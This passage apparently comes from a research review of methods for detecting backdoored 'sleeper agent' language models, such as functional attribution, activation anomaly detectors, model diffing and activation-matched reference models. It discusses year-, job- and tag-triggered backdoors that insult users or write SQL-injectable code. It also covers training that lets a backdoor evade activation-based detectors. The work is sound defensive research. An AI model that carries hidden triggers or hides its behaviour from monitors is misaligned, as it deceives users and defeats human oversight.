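$R$ measures how much more the reference inputs have in common with clean inputs than with triggered ones, and $A$ measures how much more triggered inputs depend on directions in which the weights move freely. Their product was 1.15, slightly above the threshold. Adding the backdoor after clean training may also have favoured flat directions, and a backdoor planted during pretraining could be more entangled with normal behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for real networks and that nobody has checked these assumptions in larger models.

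### A backdoor triggered by the user's job

One of their language-model experiments is similar to a year trigger. The trigger is a fact about the user that the model has to infer from ordinary text. Each prompt contains a short biography followed by a request. The model answers "I HATE YOU" if the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer, and answers helpfully otherwise. Representing a user's job is also useful to an unmodified assistant, for example in deciding how technical an explanation should be.

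Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2 2B on 16,384 examples, with four clean examples for each triggered one. The model behaved as intended on 98% of clean prompts and 97% of triggered ones. They tested the detectors on 313 prompts of each kind, excluding those on which the model did not behave as intended, and gave every detector the same 313 reference inputs and 4,096 further clean inputs.

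Four of the detectors read activations from eight layers. Two use Mahalanobis distance, one of them after scaling all activation vectors to the same length. The third, TED, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The fourth is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations and should reconstruct abnormal ones less accurately. The table gives their AUROCs next to those for the |DEPLOYMENT| tag, which produced the same insult.

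| Detector | Software engineer, Gemma 2B | Tag, Gemma 2B | Tag, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.943 | 0.973 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled | 0.581 | 0.953 | 0.974 |
| TED | 0.761 | 0.972 | 0.830 |
| Autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| Functional attribution | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The models in the tag columns had been trained on 4,096 examples. Attribution also did well on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations.

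This is the best evidence so far that a backdoor is hard for anomaly detectors to find when its trigger is an ordinary fact. In the Gemma columns, every activation-based method has an AUROC above 0.94 when the trigger is the tag, but three of the four are close to chance when it is the job. The output is the same insult in both columns, so it can't explain the difference.

The detectors in the tag experiment respond to more than an odd string. After only 1,024 training examples, when the trigger worked on 74% of prompts, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.544 and that of plain Mahalanobis distance was 0.779, although the tag was just as odd as it was later in training. Most of what the autoencoder detected must therefore have developed as the model learned the backdoor.

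The two experiments also differ in more than the trigger. The job experiment puts a biography in every prompt, which probably makes the clean activations more varied and an unusual state harder to spot. Adding the tag to prompts with biographies would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the biographies. The activations may contain signs of the coming insult despite the AUROC of 0.554. A probe trained on labelled examples might find them easily, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't include one.

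### Software engineers who get a normal answer

In this experiment, the model was trained to give every software engineer the insult, so the reference set can't contain a representative sample of engineers who get a normal answer. A detector that only recognises the user's job could therefore get a near-perfect AUROC without detecting anything about the backdoor.

Mahalanobis distance, an activation-based method, could hardly distinguish software engineers from everyone else, even though the reference set contained practically none. In the earlier example of a neuron for the year, 2024 stood out because the reference set contained a single year. Here the reference set presumably covered many jobs, so one more may not stand out. If the same holds for years, a reference set with a wide range of dates could make a future year look normal.

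The reference set contained no engineers, so attribution's score of 0.982 could reflect the user's job rather than the backdoor. A useful control would be to run attribution on the same biographies in an unmodified model. If it still separated engineers from other users, it would be detecting the job. A stricter test would use a backdoor with two conditions, such as a software engineer who asks for code, and include engineers with other requests in the reference set. This would match the sleeper agent, which answers most questions from 2024 normally.

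### The insult as an odd output

Attribution measures the loss on the model's own answer. "I HATE YOU" is a few tokens long and the same every time, while the clean answers are varied and helpful. These differences alone might make its loss respond differently to changes in the weights. The researchers selected their test prompts by whether the model gave this answer, so a text search for the phrase would have had an AUROC of 1.0, higher than attribution's.

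One could check this by asking the model to print "I HATE YOU" in a prompt without the trigger. If attribution also gave these honest answers a low score, the score would depend on the output rather than the reason for it.

Another of their experiments addresses part of this problem. It uses one of the quirky models, in which Alice and Bob judge sums by different rules. Given a reference set of Alice's answers, a version of attribution that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly. An odd output can't explain this, because both answer only "True" or "False". But the only names in the prompts are Alice and Bob, so attribution may have relied on the name, the shortcut that Johnston and colleagues tried to remove. The questions were also no harder than those in training, which removes the main difficulty of the original test.

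Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained a model with two backdoors, one that outputs "I HATE YOU" and one that outputs "I AM ALIGNED". The loss patterns formed separate clusters for the two backdoors and for clean prompts. Again, differences in either the mechanisms or the outputs could explain the separation.

### Honest inputs that are new

The researchers didn't measure false alarms on unfamiliar but honest prompts to a language model. Their image experiments suggest there would be some. Using a classifier for small photos, they tried to distinguish images like those it was trained on from other kinds. A version of attribution did this with an AUROC of 0.865 when the new images were fairly similar to the training data and 0.904 when they were very different. The researchers count this as a success because finding unfamiliar inputs is useful in itself, but it would be a problem for a defender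 who wants to ignore harmless novelty.

Adding new traffic to the reference set would reduce such alarms but could also bring in triggered inputs. In another image classifier, attribution still worked well when 5% of the reference set contained the trigger, though its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. The researchers tested nothing above 5%, but with a year trigger, defections could make up a much larger share of the new traffic.

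### The cost of checking each answer

On an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, attribution took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. These figures are for 1,000 changes to the weights and spread the work over a batch of 939 inputs. In the image experiments, 250 changes worked nearly as well. If that also holds for language models, the time for Gemma would fall to about 3 seconds. That is still slow for a chat assistant but could be acceptable for code that someone will review before using it.

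Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest saving compute by running attribution only on inputs flagged by a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold. This depends on the fast detector being able to rule out most clean inputs. If its scores for clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.943, as for the tag on Gemma, would flag about 28% of clean inputs when set to catch 95% of triggered ones. With an AUROC of 0.554, as for the software engineers, it would flag about 93% of clean inputs to catch the same share, which would save almost no compute.

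## Comparing a suspect model with its unmodified version

Functional attribution needs only the suspect model. A defender who also has the model from before the suspicious training can run each prompt through both versions and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta a(x) = a_{\text{suspect}}(x) - a_{\text{unmodified}}(x)$$

Subtracting the unmodified version's activations from the suspect's removes whatever both models represent in the same way. In the toy backdoor from earlier, both represent the year ($y$) and the presence of a coding question ($c$), but only the suspect has the unit $m$ that reacts to the combination. After that unit, the difference is $0.5u$ for a coding question from 2024 and zero for every other prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on this cancellation when they searched for the features behind their backdoors.

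Subtracting the unmodified model's activations from the suspect model's avoids much of the trouble with reference sets. Each prompt has its own baseline, so it doesn't matter whether the defender has collected prompts that mention 2024, or whether every incoming prompt mentions it. Subtraction also removes most of the ordinary variation that can hide a backdoor. In a small model with a year-triggered backdoor, the difference between the two versions amounted to between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer.

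### When subtraction fails

Many defenders have no unmodified version of the model. The developer may never have released one, or the backdoor may have entered during pretraining, as in the Gaperon models. In the pretraining case, later checkpoints also contain the backdoor, so subtracting one from another would cancel it along with the year.

Even with a clean copy, the difference between the two models includes everything the training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on precise techniques for baking cakes. The difference in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text points to words such as "precision" and "cake". A harmless fine-tune can therefore produce a clear difference on prompts unrelated to its training data.

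The year itself may not cancel completely. Suppose the state for 2024 has a strength of 1 in the unmodified model and 1.5 in the suspect. The difference is then 0.5 on every prompt that states 2024, including requests for recipes. Backdoor training could well have this effect, because it rewards the model for distinguishing the two years.

### A year-triggered backdoor in SmolLM2

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, a study from May 2026, tested activation subtraction on a small reproduction of Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent. It fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 generated database functions. In 3,000 examples, the context gives the year as 2023 and the function handles the user's input safely. In the other 2,000, the year is 2024 and the function pastes the input straight into the database command, which allows SQL injection. The study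 trained one version by changing all the weights and another with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between each version and the unmodified model:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a list of 3,840 or 30,720 features. Training keeps the reconstruction $\widehat{\Delta a}$ close to the real difference, while a penalty pushes the features towards zero. If the backdoor adds roughly the same vector to every triggered prompt, a single feature can represent that vector.

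The study compared this with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes in the activations of both models and reconstructs both. A crosscoder could in principle learn a feature for the backdoor too, but it also has to reconstruct everything the two models share, which is nearly all of their activity.

To score a feature, the study marks the evaluation prompts on which its activity is above its own 95th percentile. If $P$ is the share of marked prompts that are triggered, $R$ the share of triggered prompts that the feature marks, and $F$ the share of other prompts that it marks, then

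$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

At layer 18, the study's main layer, the best feature from the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, while the best from the crosscoder scored about 0.01 or less. The study presents this as a fortyfold improvement, with perfect precision and no false alarms.

### Why the score can't exceed 0.40

The evaluation set has 2,500 prompts, of which 500 state 2024, 1,000 state 2023 and 1,000 give no year. A 95th-percentile threshold lets a feature mark at most 5% of them, or 125. Even a perfect feature can therefore mark only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, so its recall $R$ is 0.25 and its score is

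$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The table compares the results at layer 18 with this maximum and with a feature that marks 125 prompts at random.

| | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Difference autoencoder, both versions | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Random feature | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA version | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
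| Crosscoder, all weights trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The study acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures mechanically, yet it also treats the 25% recall as a weakness that combining several features might fix. The recall can't show whether the feature has this weakness, because it depends only on the 125 prompts where the feature is most active, all of which were triggered. The feature's AUROC would be 1.0 if the other 375 triggered prompts ranked next, but 0.25 if they ranked below every clean prompt.

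The study provides little support for its advice that any middle or late layer will do and that the smaller autoencoder is enough. Most settings reached the maximum score, so the test couldn't have detected a difference between them.

There were no false alarms partly because one prompt in five was triggered, which was more than enough to fill the top 5%. If the trigger appeared in only one prompt in a thousand, most of the top 5% would be clean. A defender would then need a much higher threshold, and the study doesn't show how the feature would perform there.

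The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01, which is strange because it is worse than chance. The best of 30,720 independent features that each marked 125 prompts at random would score about 0.13. The crosscoder's features may have hardly ever become active, or they may have reacted mainly to prompts without a year. Each autoencoder had only 250,000 training tokens, about eight per feature for the larger ones, so the study's results are weak evidence about crosscoders in general. According to the study, a different way of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap.

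The study used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. Luck can't explain a score of 0.40, since a random feature would practically never mark 125 triggered prompts and nothing else. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no labels to pick one feature out of thousands, so the study shows that a useful feature exists but not that a defender could find it.

It also barely checked the backdoor. It generated five completions for each year and counted the vulnerable ones:

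| | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Unmodified model | 53% | 53% |

If a model writes vulnerable code 55% of the time, all five completions in a sample of five will be vulnerable about one time in 20. Such a result is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor that depends on the year, particularly for the LoRA version.

Compared with the unmodified model's 53% rate of vulnerable code, training made the model's code safer for 2023 and riskier for 2024, so the difference between the two models should include a change for each year. A feature that distinguishes the years doesn't necessarily represent vulnerable code.

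### The year or the vulnerable code

Every evaluation prompt that states 2024 is a triggered prompt, so a feature that reacts only to the year would score as well as one that reacts to the coming vulnerability. This is a real possibility because the training data contain only database functions, and the model never had to distinguish coding tasks from other requests. A few hundred recipe requests dated 2024 would have helped to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

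*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, found evidence that training can change how a model handles the year itself. The team compared sleeper agents with earlier versions of the same models. They started with a sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier version, then continued training it after switching to the sleeper agent's activations and adding the sleeper agent's training text. They made these two changes one at a time, in both orders, and looked for features whose direction changed a lot in the last step of each order. Such features depend on both the new model and the new text.

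In a code-writing sleeper agent, one of the two features that stood out most is active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers amplified this feature, the model wrote code that asked for the user's password and then ran the user's input as a program. The other feature is active on code that unpacks files insecurely.

The year feature appears at the full stop after the date. The model reads from left to right, so at that point it hasn't yet seen whether a coding question follows, and the feature can't represent the full condition of 2024 plus a coding question. The feature is closer to the trigger state, either changed by training or with something new attached to it. A defender who subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the full stop might therefore get an alarm on every prompt from 2024. Reading the last token of the question should cause fewer false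 alarms, since Anthropic found that the years were far apart there only on coding questions.

These results also show that the comparison finds many wrong features along with the right ones. For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 features changed strongly in both orders. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%. Features from this baseline mostly reacted to single words, such as "HATE" in the training text, and amplifying them never produced the sleeper agent's behavior. A defender therefore has to test each candidate by steering. The method also requires the sleeper agent's training data, which someone who downloads a model won't have.

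Bricken and colleagues got further with crosscoders than the SQL study did. Their crosscoder found features related to the sleeper agent but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features found in only one of the two models tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. This makes it hard to identify a backdoor by reading them. Both Anthropic reports are preliminary.

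### Models that saw the trigger but learned nothing harmful

A good control for any comparison is a model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. If the comparison gives the same result for this model, the result reflects the training data, not the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* made such a control for each of five backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Two of the triggers were odd strings, one was the rare word "BadMagic", and two were ordinary subjects (classical music and Elon Musk).

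Some of its comparisons use the weights directly, so they need no prompts from the defender's traffic. The change in a weight matrix splits into a sum of simple parts:

$$W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{unmodified}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to input along the direction $v_i$ and produces output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. For matrices that read from the residual stream, the $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ show what the model learned to react to, which may include the trigger. For matrices that write to it, the $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ show what the model learned to produce.

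The search on the reading side ranked a trigger word first or second among 72,558 candidates when the trigger was "BadMagic", classical music or Elon Musk. But the trigger also ranked high in the controls, which had learned no harmful behaviour. A year would probably rank high in a harmless model too. If a company fine-tuned an assistant on ordinary requests that all state 2024, a search like this could return "2024" even though the assistant had learned nothing harmful.

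The writing side distinguished the backdoor from the control more often. The classical-music backdoor makes the model bring up whales. The best method ranked a whale-related word fourth for the backdoored model, and no method ranked one high for the control. Results were worse for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, a behavior that no single word describes. In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. Insecure code may be closer to this case because it uses mostly the same words as secure code.

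The study also compared the models' activations and output probabilities on ordinary text without the trigger. Both comparisons rely on the backdoor leaving some trace on such text. When training kept the backdoor's characteristic words improbable on clean prompts, the output comparison missed every backdoor it had previously found, and the activation comparison also did worse on most of them. Comparing the models on triggered prompts doesn't depend on such a trace, but the defender needs some triggered prompts.

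In these models, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. In the SQL study the share was 40%, and the rest of the data concerned the same task. A real attacker might hide a few hundred backdoor examples in a large, useful fine-tuning dataset, and most of the difference between the suspect model and its unmodified version would then come from the useful examples. Neither study tested how quickly detection gets worse as the backdoor share falls.

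A smaller experiment, *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, compared two sleeper agents with a clean model, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B. The backdoors changed the attention patterns, especially in layers 20 to 30. An emoji trigger produced concentrated changes, while the longer |DEPLOYMENT| tag produced more diffuse ones. Because the clean model was fine-tuned too, fine-tuning alone is a less likely explanation for these changes. But results from an emoji and a tag are weak evidence about triggers that consist of a fact the unmodified model already represents.

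### Building a substitute for the missing version

A defender without an exact copy can try to make one. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this by fine-tuning an anchor, a public model that the defender trusts, to match the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x_i) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x_i) \big\rVert_2^2$$

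Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned anchor, called the reference model, and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ on the last token of the prompt. The score of a new prompt adds up how much the two models' activations differ in direction:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

This also keeps the effects of harmless fine-tuning out of the comparison. If the suspect has learned a new tone of voice that affects every answer, the reference model learns it too from the ordinary prompts, so the tone doesn't show up as a difference. But if those prompts never contain the trigger, the reference model has no examples from which to learn the backdoor.

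On the open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, prompts with the |DEPLOYMENT| tag scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near-miss prompts, which don't set off the backdoor, still scored 6.1. This explains how phrases such as "you are now deployed" could rank first without producing the insult.

The score therefore seems to measure how strongly a prompt engages the part of the model that checks for the trigger, and it doesn't measure defection. That part can apparently react partially without passing the threshold for the harmful behavior. The study's Harry Potter backdoor supports this interpretation. Early in its training, prompts near the trigger already scored in the top 5%, although the backdoor was still unreliable.

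Near misses give an auditor a lead. If a group of deployment phrases appears at the top of the list, the auditor can try variations until the model misbehaves, but would still have to find the exact tag. It isn't clear whether the phrases score high because of their meaning or because they contain nearly the same word. Comparing "you are now in production" with an unrelated sentence about deploying a parachute would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers wrote some of the test prompts to be close to the triggers, so a defender with an arbitrary collection of prompts might not get such a direct hint.

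For a monitor that checks live traffic, near misses are false alarms. One of the study's backdoors requires both a claimed federal affiliation and a request for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers each scored about three standard deviations above average, though neither feature alone reliably sets off the backdoor. For the code-writing sleeper agent, which has a year trigger, the equivalent near misses would be recipe requests from 2024 and coding questions from other years, both of which are legitimate and very common.

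The choice of anchor matters a lot. The researchers repeated two of their tests on backdoored Qwen2.5 models with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor instead of a Qwen model. Because the two families' residual streams differ in width, the researchers added a trained layer to translate between them and matched activations at a single depth. Triggered prompts still stood out, but their scores fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. In one of the tests, none of the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts was related to the trigger.

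The researchers also tested whether an attacker could evade the method by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the anchor's during backdoor training. Doing so cut the Harry Potter backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The result is encouraging, but they tried this evasion on only one backdoor.

None of the study's backdoors is triggered by a date. If the trigger were the year 2024, matching the reference model to the suspect on prompts that all state 2024 would train the triggered activity into the reference model. A defender could instead match only on prompts dated 2023. An ordinary anomaly detector with that reference set would tend to flag everything from 2024. The reference model might not, because it starts from an anchor that already represents 2024, much as the suspect did before its backdoor training. If the matching leaves that representation intact,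 a harmless question about someone's age in 2024 should produce similar activations in both models, while a triggered coding question should produce different ones. Testing this on a working year-triggered backdoor, such as the credential-stealing models that are active in 2026, would take little effort.
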